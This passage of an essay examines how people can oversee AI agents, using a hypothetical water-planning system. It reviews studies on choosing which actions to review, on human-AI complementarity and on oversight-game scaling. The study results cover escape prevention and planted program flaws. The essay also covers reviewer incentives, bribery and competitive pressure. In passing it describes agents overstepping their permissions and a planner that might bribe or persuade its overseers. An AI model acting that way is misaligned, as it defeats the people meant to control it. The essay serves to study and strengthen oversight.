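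The table shows roughly how many staff the organisation with 30,000 agents would need under several ways of choosing what to review. The estimates allow ten minutes to judge each plan and one minute for each other item. The percentages for doubtful and irreversible cases come from studies of other tasks, so the staff numbers are only rough illustrations.

| What people have to judge | People needed at every hour | What decides which questions reach them |
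|---|---|---|
| Every request | 3,000 | The agent, which chooses when to ask |
| The 15 percent of requests that an AI rater is least sure about | 450 | The rater's confidence and a cut-off that somebody sets |
| One plan a day from each agent | 208 | The agent, which chooses what the plan mentions |
| A random 1 percent of requests | 30 | Whoever runs the lottery |
| The 0.8 percent of requests that can't be undone | 24 | Whatever classifies an action as irreversible |

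Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by AI agents. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and it considered each one in isolation.

Small errors in this classification would matter. The 30,000 agents would make 180,000 requests an hour, of which 1,440 would be irreversible. If the classifier wrongly labelled 5 percent of those as reversible, 72 irreversible actions an hour would go ahead without anyone being asked. The classifier would also have to account for effects outside the computer. For example, a command can close a sluice gate that an agent has opened, but it can't bring back the water that has flowed out.

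Random sampling keeps an agent from predicting which actions people will check, and it works best against faults that recur. If a planner makes the same mistake in 100 actions, and people check 1 percent of all actions and notice every mistake they see, they have a 63 percent chance of catching it at least once. If they notice only 13.6 percent of the mistakes they see, like the testers, their chance falls to 13 percent. A single disastrous action has a 99 percent chance of not being checked. Sampling therefore suits audits of routine work, but a decision such as whether to flood a valley should always go to people.

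Standing rules let people decide thousands of cases at once, but tired users tend to write permissive rules. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones for this reason.

Rules also have gaps. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. A rule against flooding inhabited houses, for example, might not stop the planner from buying out the residents and then flooding the empty houses. Another AI model could interpret the rules, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents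 exceeding their authority when the instructions were ambiguous.

Some users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns versus 5 percent for new users. This may be a better use of attention than approving every command. Still, the user has to notice the problem in time, and a system that acts much faster than people may finish before anyone can interrupt.

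Products often combine several filters. The coding tool Cursor lets many of its agent's commands run without review because they are on an approved list or run in an isolated part of the computer. An AI classifier reviews the rest and blocks about 4 percent of them. The agent can then look for a safer way to do the job. Only about 7 percent of conversations interrupt the user.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

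People would use their attention best if they saw only the cases that an AI system was likely to get wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating this 50 times per sentence. The researchers measured its confidence by the share of judgements that agreed.

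The AI rater judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, while people recruited online, deciding by majority vote, judged 80.6 percent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the rater's confidence was 62 percent or lower, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the rater 60.5 percent. When people decided those 280 and the AI rater decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent.

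Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 percent, when people could see the search results and quotations that the AI rater had found. If they also saw the rater's reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow the rater even when it was wrong. Once people had more practice, they no longer benefited from seeing the evidence, and seeing the rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues call the best combination of people and AI a "moving target".

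By their figures, the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, of which only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. No person checked the other 125 or so, because the rater was more confident about them. In the same way, a water planner that was confidently wrong about the rock would not ask anyone about it.

Later studies tried the method on a wider range of tasks and got weaker results. The tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included scientific knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents.

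| Study | AI alone | People alone | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | −0.3 points, on average |

The method helped little in the later studies because the AI models' confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right and the AI model was wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions. Someone who always knew which to believe would have reached 78 percent accuracy, but no method for choosing between them consistently came close.

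AI assistance could even make people's judgement less useful. In a study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw three possible answers from the model were right on 20.6 percent of the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.7 percent for people without help. People recognised 89.7 percent of unsafe plans without assistance, but 81.2 or 84.9 percent with it, depending on the kind. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't show that the assistance caused the difference. Still, the disappointing results come partly from a supporter of the approach, Rishub Jain, who helped lead all three studies.

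Anthropic's experiment shows a similar overlap between human and AI mistakes. The testers refused 15 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If people tend to miss the same dangerous commands as the model, referring more of those commands to people won't help much.

### Questions beyond the people who answer

Referral to people works only if they are sometimes right when the AI system is wrong. Such cases should be rarer with a superintelligent system, at least on questions of fact. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen grows. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one side tried to supervise the other.

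They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means that a player should win about ten games for every one they lose. One game was Mafia, where villagers try to identify a killer among them. In the others, a judge decided a debate, an inspector looked for a hidden flaw in a program, and a monitor tried to stop a fictional AI system from escaping. From the results, the researchers estimated how often an overseer would succeed if the other system were 400 points ahead in general ability:

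| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge would be right half the time just by guessing. The estimates fall further as the stronger system improves.

These figures are fairly generous because they allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still, and the researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so five steps that each work 90 percent of the time would all succeed only 59 percent of the time. People supervising a superintelligent system this way would directly check only the weakest model in the chain.

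The type of task matters as well as the gap. In three of the games, greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. The exception was finding flaws in programs, where stronger models improved faster at planting working flaws than at finding them. Engels and colleagues suggest designing oversight around tasks that favour the overseer.

These results suggest that an overseer who copes with today's systems may fail against much stronger ones, even if the form of oversight stays the same. The numbers are not forecasts of how a water minister would do, because no people took part, the games were simple, and the researchers had told the models to deceive one another. The measure of general ability also came from a public chatbot ranking, which may partly reflect what users like.

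More people won't necessarily close the gap, because a larger vote is more reliable only if the voters understand the question well enough to do better than guessing. If each of the 500 residents independently has a 55 percent chance of judging the rock correctly, the majority will be right about 99 percent of the time. If misleading evidence lowers each resident's chance to 45 percent, the majority will be right about 1 percent of the time.

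Difficulty and volume also make each other worse. Engels and colleagues point out that if a single failure would mean losing control permanently, the chance of staying in control shrinks with every test. If people judge such decisions correctly 99 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they have about a 50 percent chance of making 69 decisions without a fatal mistake. Asking fewer questions helps only if the planner also makes fewer decisions on which control depends.

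Jain and colleagues expect people to remain the better judges of their own preferences, particularly in situations nobody has faced before. For a proposed dam, this suggests asking residents how much they value the valley and leaving experts and machines to assess the strength of the rock. But the residents' answer may depend on whether the dam would flood 140 homes or 400, and they would have to trust somebody else for that number.

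## What the participants and their employers stand to gain

People with the time and knowledge to answer a question well can still answer it badly, because careful reading takes effort and somebody else usually gets most of the benefit. A resident with a house in the valley has plenty of reason to make an effort, but she may also have a reason to lie. The organisation that asks the questions may find it would make more money if it stopped asking.

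### The price of careful reading

Suppose the government pays people to check the water planner's work orders, and a reader values the effort of reading one carefully at $1. One order in 1,000 is bad, and the government audits one in 20. A careful reader catches every bad order, a careless reader catches none, and an audit always reveals a miss. A careless reader is therefore caught only when an order is both bad and audited, which happens once in 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 orders. Reading carefully is worth the effort to her only if the penalty for being caught is more than $20,000.

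A reader who earns a few dollars an order can't pay a fine of that size. The government could instead pay her a $20,000 bonus for each audited order she judged correctly. But 999 orders in 1,000 are acceptable, so even a careless reader would collect the bonus on nearly every audited order, and the government would spend about $1,000 an order to get $1 worth of careful reading.

Planted tests are much cheaper. If the government makes one item in 20 a deliberately bad order, a careless reader fails a test every 20 items, so care pays as soon as a failure costs her more than $20. A bonus of just over $20 for each test she passes would also work, and would cost the government about $1 an item. The advantage of planted tests grows as the planner improves:

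| Share of real orders that are bad | Penalty needed with audits | Penalty needed with planted tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | $20 |

Real readers fall between perfect and useless. If careful reading catches 60 percent of bad orders and careless reading catches 10 percent, every figure in the table doubles. The calculation also ignores pride, habit and concern for the people downstream, which make some readers careful without any penalty.

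Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to keep people working carefully grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI system's error rate. For more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect record or for agreeing with other readers, the minimum they prove grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p, but still has no upper limit. With planted tests, a reader's effort depends on how often the tests appear and how much she earns by passing them, not on p. Their experiments used simulated readers, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

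The tests also have to look like ordinary work. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI system's output or reusing its past mistakes. Past mistakes are harder to recognise as tests, but an accurate system makes few.

Many airports already use planted tests. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the security officer has to spot it. At many airports, EU rules require officers who miss too many to retrain and pass an exam before they return to screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted images. However, when 51 of the officers rated a sample of these images, they judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of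 a small purse. Officers who learn to recognise the fakes could score well and still miss a real gun.

Planted tests may help even people who are already trying, because adding fake targets makes targets less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when the targets appeared in 2 percent of images than when they appeared in 50 percent.

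To test the people who read the water planner's orders, the government could plant an order that opens the wrong sluice gate. But it would struggle to invent a bad order that only a superintelligent system could think of, so the readers would practise on mistakes that people already understand. Planted tests are also better suited to frequent, routine questions, because a region can't hold a vote on a fake dam every month to keep its residents alert.

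### Readers who ask a chatbot

A reader can also avoid the effort by giving the question to a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers used a language model.

In a follow-up on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, an estimated 30 percent or so of workers used a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tried to discourage this. When they told workers not to use a language model and showed the text as an image to prevent copying, the estimate fell from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose speed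 or pasted text gave them away admitted using one.

Summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so these figures probably overstate the problem for other tasks. Later studies suggest that the platform matters a lot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found rates from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 others with the work they had submitted. It found that AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few workers, but researchers routinely approved them. The histories were donated, and people who cheat heavily may be less willing to donate theirs.

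Employers may not notice or mind when participants submit AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing some written by a language model. Six of the 44 used those answers like any others. An employer who checks only quality might prefer AI-written answers. In the Prolific study, the AI-written summaries kept more of the essential terms than the human ones, although they were more alike.

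That similarity matters if the answers are supposed to control the planner. When a resident pastes the planner's question into a chatbot and returns the reply, the government receives a prediction but believes a person answered. If 100 residents use the same chatbot, the government is in effect counting one model's output 100 times. If the planner's developer also made the chatbot, the planner may partly be approving its own plan.

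AI training has the same weakness. In Patel's podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman suggested that people hired to label training data might be pasting the work into their favourite chatbot. He thought this might partly explain why different companies' models write so similarly.

### Answering to win

Residents who care about the result are less likely to leave the answer to a chatbot, but they may give a false answer to get a better result. Of the 500 residents whose preferences form a cycle, 200 rank the options dam, plant, neither; 175 rank them plant, neither, dam; and 125 rank them neither, dam, plant. Suppose the planner uses a Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place.

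| How residents rank the options | Dam | Plant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody is sincere | 525 | 550 | 425 |
| 50 dam supporters put the plant last | 525 | 500 | 475 |
| All 200 dam supporters put the plant last | 525 | 350 | 625 |

If everyone votes sincerely, the plant wins. If 50 of the 200 dam supporters pretend to like the plant least, the dam wins, but if all 200 do, the region builds nothing, which is the result they like least. This works only if between 26 and 99 of them lie, so they would need to know roughly how everyone else would vote and be able to coordinate, and an AI adviser could help with both.

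Developers face the problem of strategic answers when they train models on people's ratings, because the standard method combines the ratings in a way that resembles a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters have a reason to answer strategically once they understand the method.

Some rules do reward sincerity. Suppose five residents say how much the valley is worth, in millions of dollars, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4. If the last resident says 60 instead of 6, the average rises to 14.8, so she can raise the result by exaggerating. But the median, the middle answer, stays at 4. She can move the median only by answering below 4, which would move it further from what she believes.

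A rule is "strategyproof" if nobody can get a better result by lying, whatever the others answer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for training on the ratings of people who disagree are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one person can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad for everyone by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

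They also prove that making sincerity everyone's best strategy can greatly reduce the average benefit. With k people, any strategyproof method will in some cases deliver at most 1/k of the average benefit the best system would provide. For 500 residents, that is 0.2 percent. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof vote must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. The region could let the minister decide or take the plant off the ballot, and either could be terrible for most residents.

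Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians that is nearly strategyproof. The gain from lying shrinks as each person rates more examples, and the result approaches the best one as the numbers of people and ratings grow. But the guarantee assumes that the system can adjust every feature of the outcome independently. The planner can't do this, because filling the reservoir floods the valley.

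*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. This may be enough if misreporting takes some effort and the possible gain is small.

A lottery can also remove the reason to lie. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse "random dictatorship", in which everybody answers and a lottery picks one person whose answer decides. A participant's answer matters only if she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for, so she gains nothing by lying. For the 500 residents, this gives the dam a 40 percent chance, the plant 35 percent and neither 25 percent. The region could easily end up with a dam that 300 residents think is worse than nothing.

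Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when a system makes many small decisions, a single model can match the lottery's average effects without drawing anyone. They also show that voting separately on each question is strategyproof. Separate votes suit separate questions, but choosing among the dam, the plant and doing nothing is a single question.

### Bribes and threats

These rules assume that a person cares only about what is decided. A bribe or a threat changes what she gains by giving a particular answer, so even a strategyproof rule would carry out an answer that somebody had bought or coerced.

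Suppose a construction company would make $10 million from the dam. If the minister decides alone, the company could offer her almost all of it. If 500 residents decide by majority and 200 already support the dam, the company needs 51 more votes and can offer about $196,000 for each. Most people would find that tempting, so a large panel isn't necessarily too expensive to bribe. Its main advantage is that someone may report the offer. If each person approached has a 2 percent chance of doing so, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 51 will.

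A larger panel also gives each member less reason to study the question. If the other 499 residents are each equally likely to vote either way, one vote has about a 3.6 percent chance of deciding the result. A resident who would lose $1,000 from the wrong decision therefore gains at most about $36 by working out the right one. Among 500,000 voters she would gain about $1, or almost nothing if one side is well ahead.

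A secret ballot stops the company from checking how a resident voted, so she can take its money and vote as she likes. Someone who has threatened her also can't tell whether she gave in. But secrecy prevents the government from rewarding careful readers or fining careless ones, because it can't see their answers. Signed answers therefore suit paid experts who check facts, and secret answers suit residents who say what they value.

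Drawing the panel by lot shortly before the vote gives a briber little time to find its members. The members would then have to be kept out of reach until they voted, as some juries are. The planner is harder to guard against because it has to talk to the panel, and it may have more to offer than a construction company, such as a job for one member or a treatment for another's sick child. A script could require the planner to put every offer of compensation in the published plan and to make it to everyone the project harms, however they vote. Somebody would still have to watch for private offers, and a persuasive system may win members over without offering them anything.

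### When the employer would rather do without people

Suppose the government employs the readers and loses $50,000 on each bad work order they miss. If one order in 1,000 is bad, careless reading costs the government an average of $50 an order, which $1 of effort per order would prevent. But if the government can only get that effort through a bonus scheme that costs $1,000 an order, it saves money by dismissing the readers and accepting the losses.

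Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a rational firm might respond by delaying a better AI system, relying on it entirely, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people attentive. Some evidence supports the last option. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI assistant spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for this difference. However, a worse water planner would probably also produce more of the bad plans that oversight is meant to catch.

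Competition adds to the pressure. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) said that AI systems better than people at nearly every job would create "strong economic incentives" to let them run companies, and perhaps armies and governments. They would decide faster than people and be easier to manage. He suggested building systems that ask for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing somebody. The person approving the action would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, so the system might need to teach her the background and quiz her.

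Schulman expected pressure to abandon this requirement because it would slow things down. He was more worried that regulators would use it to block useful work, and compared the requirement to the conductors a union had kept on New York's subway.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, put the competitive argument more strongly. He said that if the slowest step limits a firm's speed, a firm that keeps people in its important decisions will lose to one that doesn't, and that the same may be true of countries. Schulman replied that governments would then need to forbid firms with no people in the loop, and that either every country or the companies that supply the models would have to agree. Patel objected that somebody would have to define which decisions are important and monitor every firm. Schulman also questioned whether firms run by AI would be better. They might do well most of the time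 but occasionally fail very badly, which would give their owners a practical reason to keep people involved.

Claude Code is a small, recent example. When Anthropic made automated approval the default, it reported that teams and businesses using it produced about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so productive teams may have been quicker to adopt the feature, and more changes don't always mean better software. But a firm that believed the figure would find it hard to go back to asking people for approval.

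Anthropic also had a safety argument, since its model had refused dangerous commands far more often than human testers did. Among flagged sessions from ordinary use, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users choose their own mode, so the kind of work they do may explain some of the gap. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, engineers stay in the loop by reviewing changes after agents have finished them unattended.

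This case shows that a company can make such a change within months, without a law or public vote. But speed and safety favored the same choice here, so the case doesn't show what a company would do if human review were slow but effective.

### Who holds the remaining power

The effects could add up across a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems replace people in those roles, a state has less reason to listen to its citizens, even if no machine rebels and every replacement looks sensible by itself. Citizens could still vote, but the government would have much less reason to respect the result. The argument is a forecast based on history and economics, so it is hard to test in advance.

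If competition removes most people from the loop, the few who remain become very powerful. Suppose the water minister and two officials are the only people whose approval the planner needs. They could approve projects that enrich their families, order the planner to find weaknesses in their rivals, and approve a change to the script that keeps them in office. An obedient system makes this easier because it could do much of the work that now requires other people. Today, a minister who wants to flood a valley illegally needs engineers, clerks and police, any of whom may refuse or tell a journalist.

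Making a superintelligent system obey more reliably would protect people from the system but expose them to whoever gives it orders. Rahwan points out that in a democracy, citizens don't handle the details of government, but they can replace the people who do. The public would keep that power only if someone other than the participants in the dialogue controlled who takes part.

### Making care worth the effort

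Liability gives an organisation a reason to keep people who catch mistakes, but the reason is weaker when an accident could do more damage than the organisation can pay for. Suppose a company would save $1 million a year by dismissing its reviewers, but this would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage. The added harm averages $5 million a year, so the reviewers are worth keeping. But if the company owns only $200 million, it can lose no more than that, so its own added loss averages $200,000 a year and it would save money by dismissing them.

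Compulsory insurance for the full $5 billion could correct this, because an insurer who understood the risk would charge at least $5 million more a year to cover an organisation without the reviewers. This works for accidents that leave courts functioning and insurers able to pay, but it gives no protection against the permanent loss of control that worries many AI researchers. The law would also need to hold the organisation responsible, because otherwise the organisation could employ a reviewer mainly to take the blame.

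Professional duty gives the reader more to lose. An engineer's licence might be worth $500,000 in future earnings, well above the $20,000 loss that makes care worthwhile when one order in 1,000 is bad. If a single audited miss would end her career, that threat makes care worthwhile until bad orders become rarer than one in 25,000. Below that rate, she would gain by skimming. A profession also trains its members to take pride in the work, but Knowledge at Wharton doubts that professional norms can sustain attention when an AI system rarely fails.

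An employer who hires and dismisses readers can be tempted to keep the ones who approve quickly. If an independent public body chose the readers, paid them and set their terms of office, a reader could refuse a work order without risking her job. Regular rotation would also make it harder for a small group to turn its position into lasting power. Public selection wouldn't motivate a reader who makes no effort, so the body would still need planted tests.

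Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

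These duties have not yet begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The listed uses include safety components in the water supply, but a planner that only chooses what to build might not count as a safety component.

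The articles give overseers the means to intervene but no incentive to look for mistakes. Neither article sets a minimum share of mistakes that an overseer must catch, as the airport rules do for planted weapons. A regulator could add such a minimum by requiring tests with planted mistakes and publishing the results.

Because the law's start dates are staggered, researchers could test whether it changes anything. They could begin planting tests in both groups of systems before December 2027 and continue until August 2028. If the duties work, overseers in the first group should catch more of the tests during those eight months, while those in the second group should catch about as many as before. The researchers would also need to check real mistakes that came to light later, in case overseers had only learned to recognise the tests. To measure resistance to bribery, they could have actors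 offer bribes to overseers who had agreed in advance to unannounced checks, and count how many reported the offers.

Evidence about competition would take longer to collect. If the remedies work, organisations should keep their overseers after rivals have dropped theirs, and the overseers should go on catching planted mistakes as real ones become rarer. An organisation's statement that a person approved each decision is weak evidence of either, since an overseer who approves everything would produce the same record.
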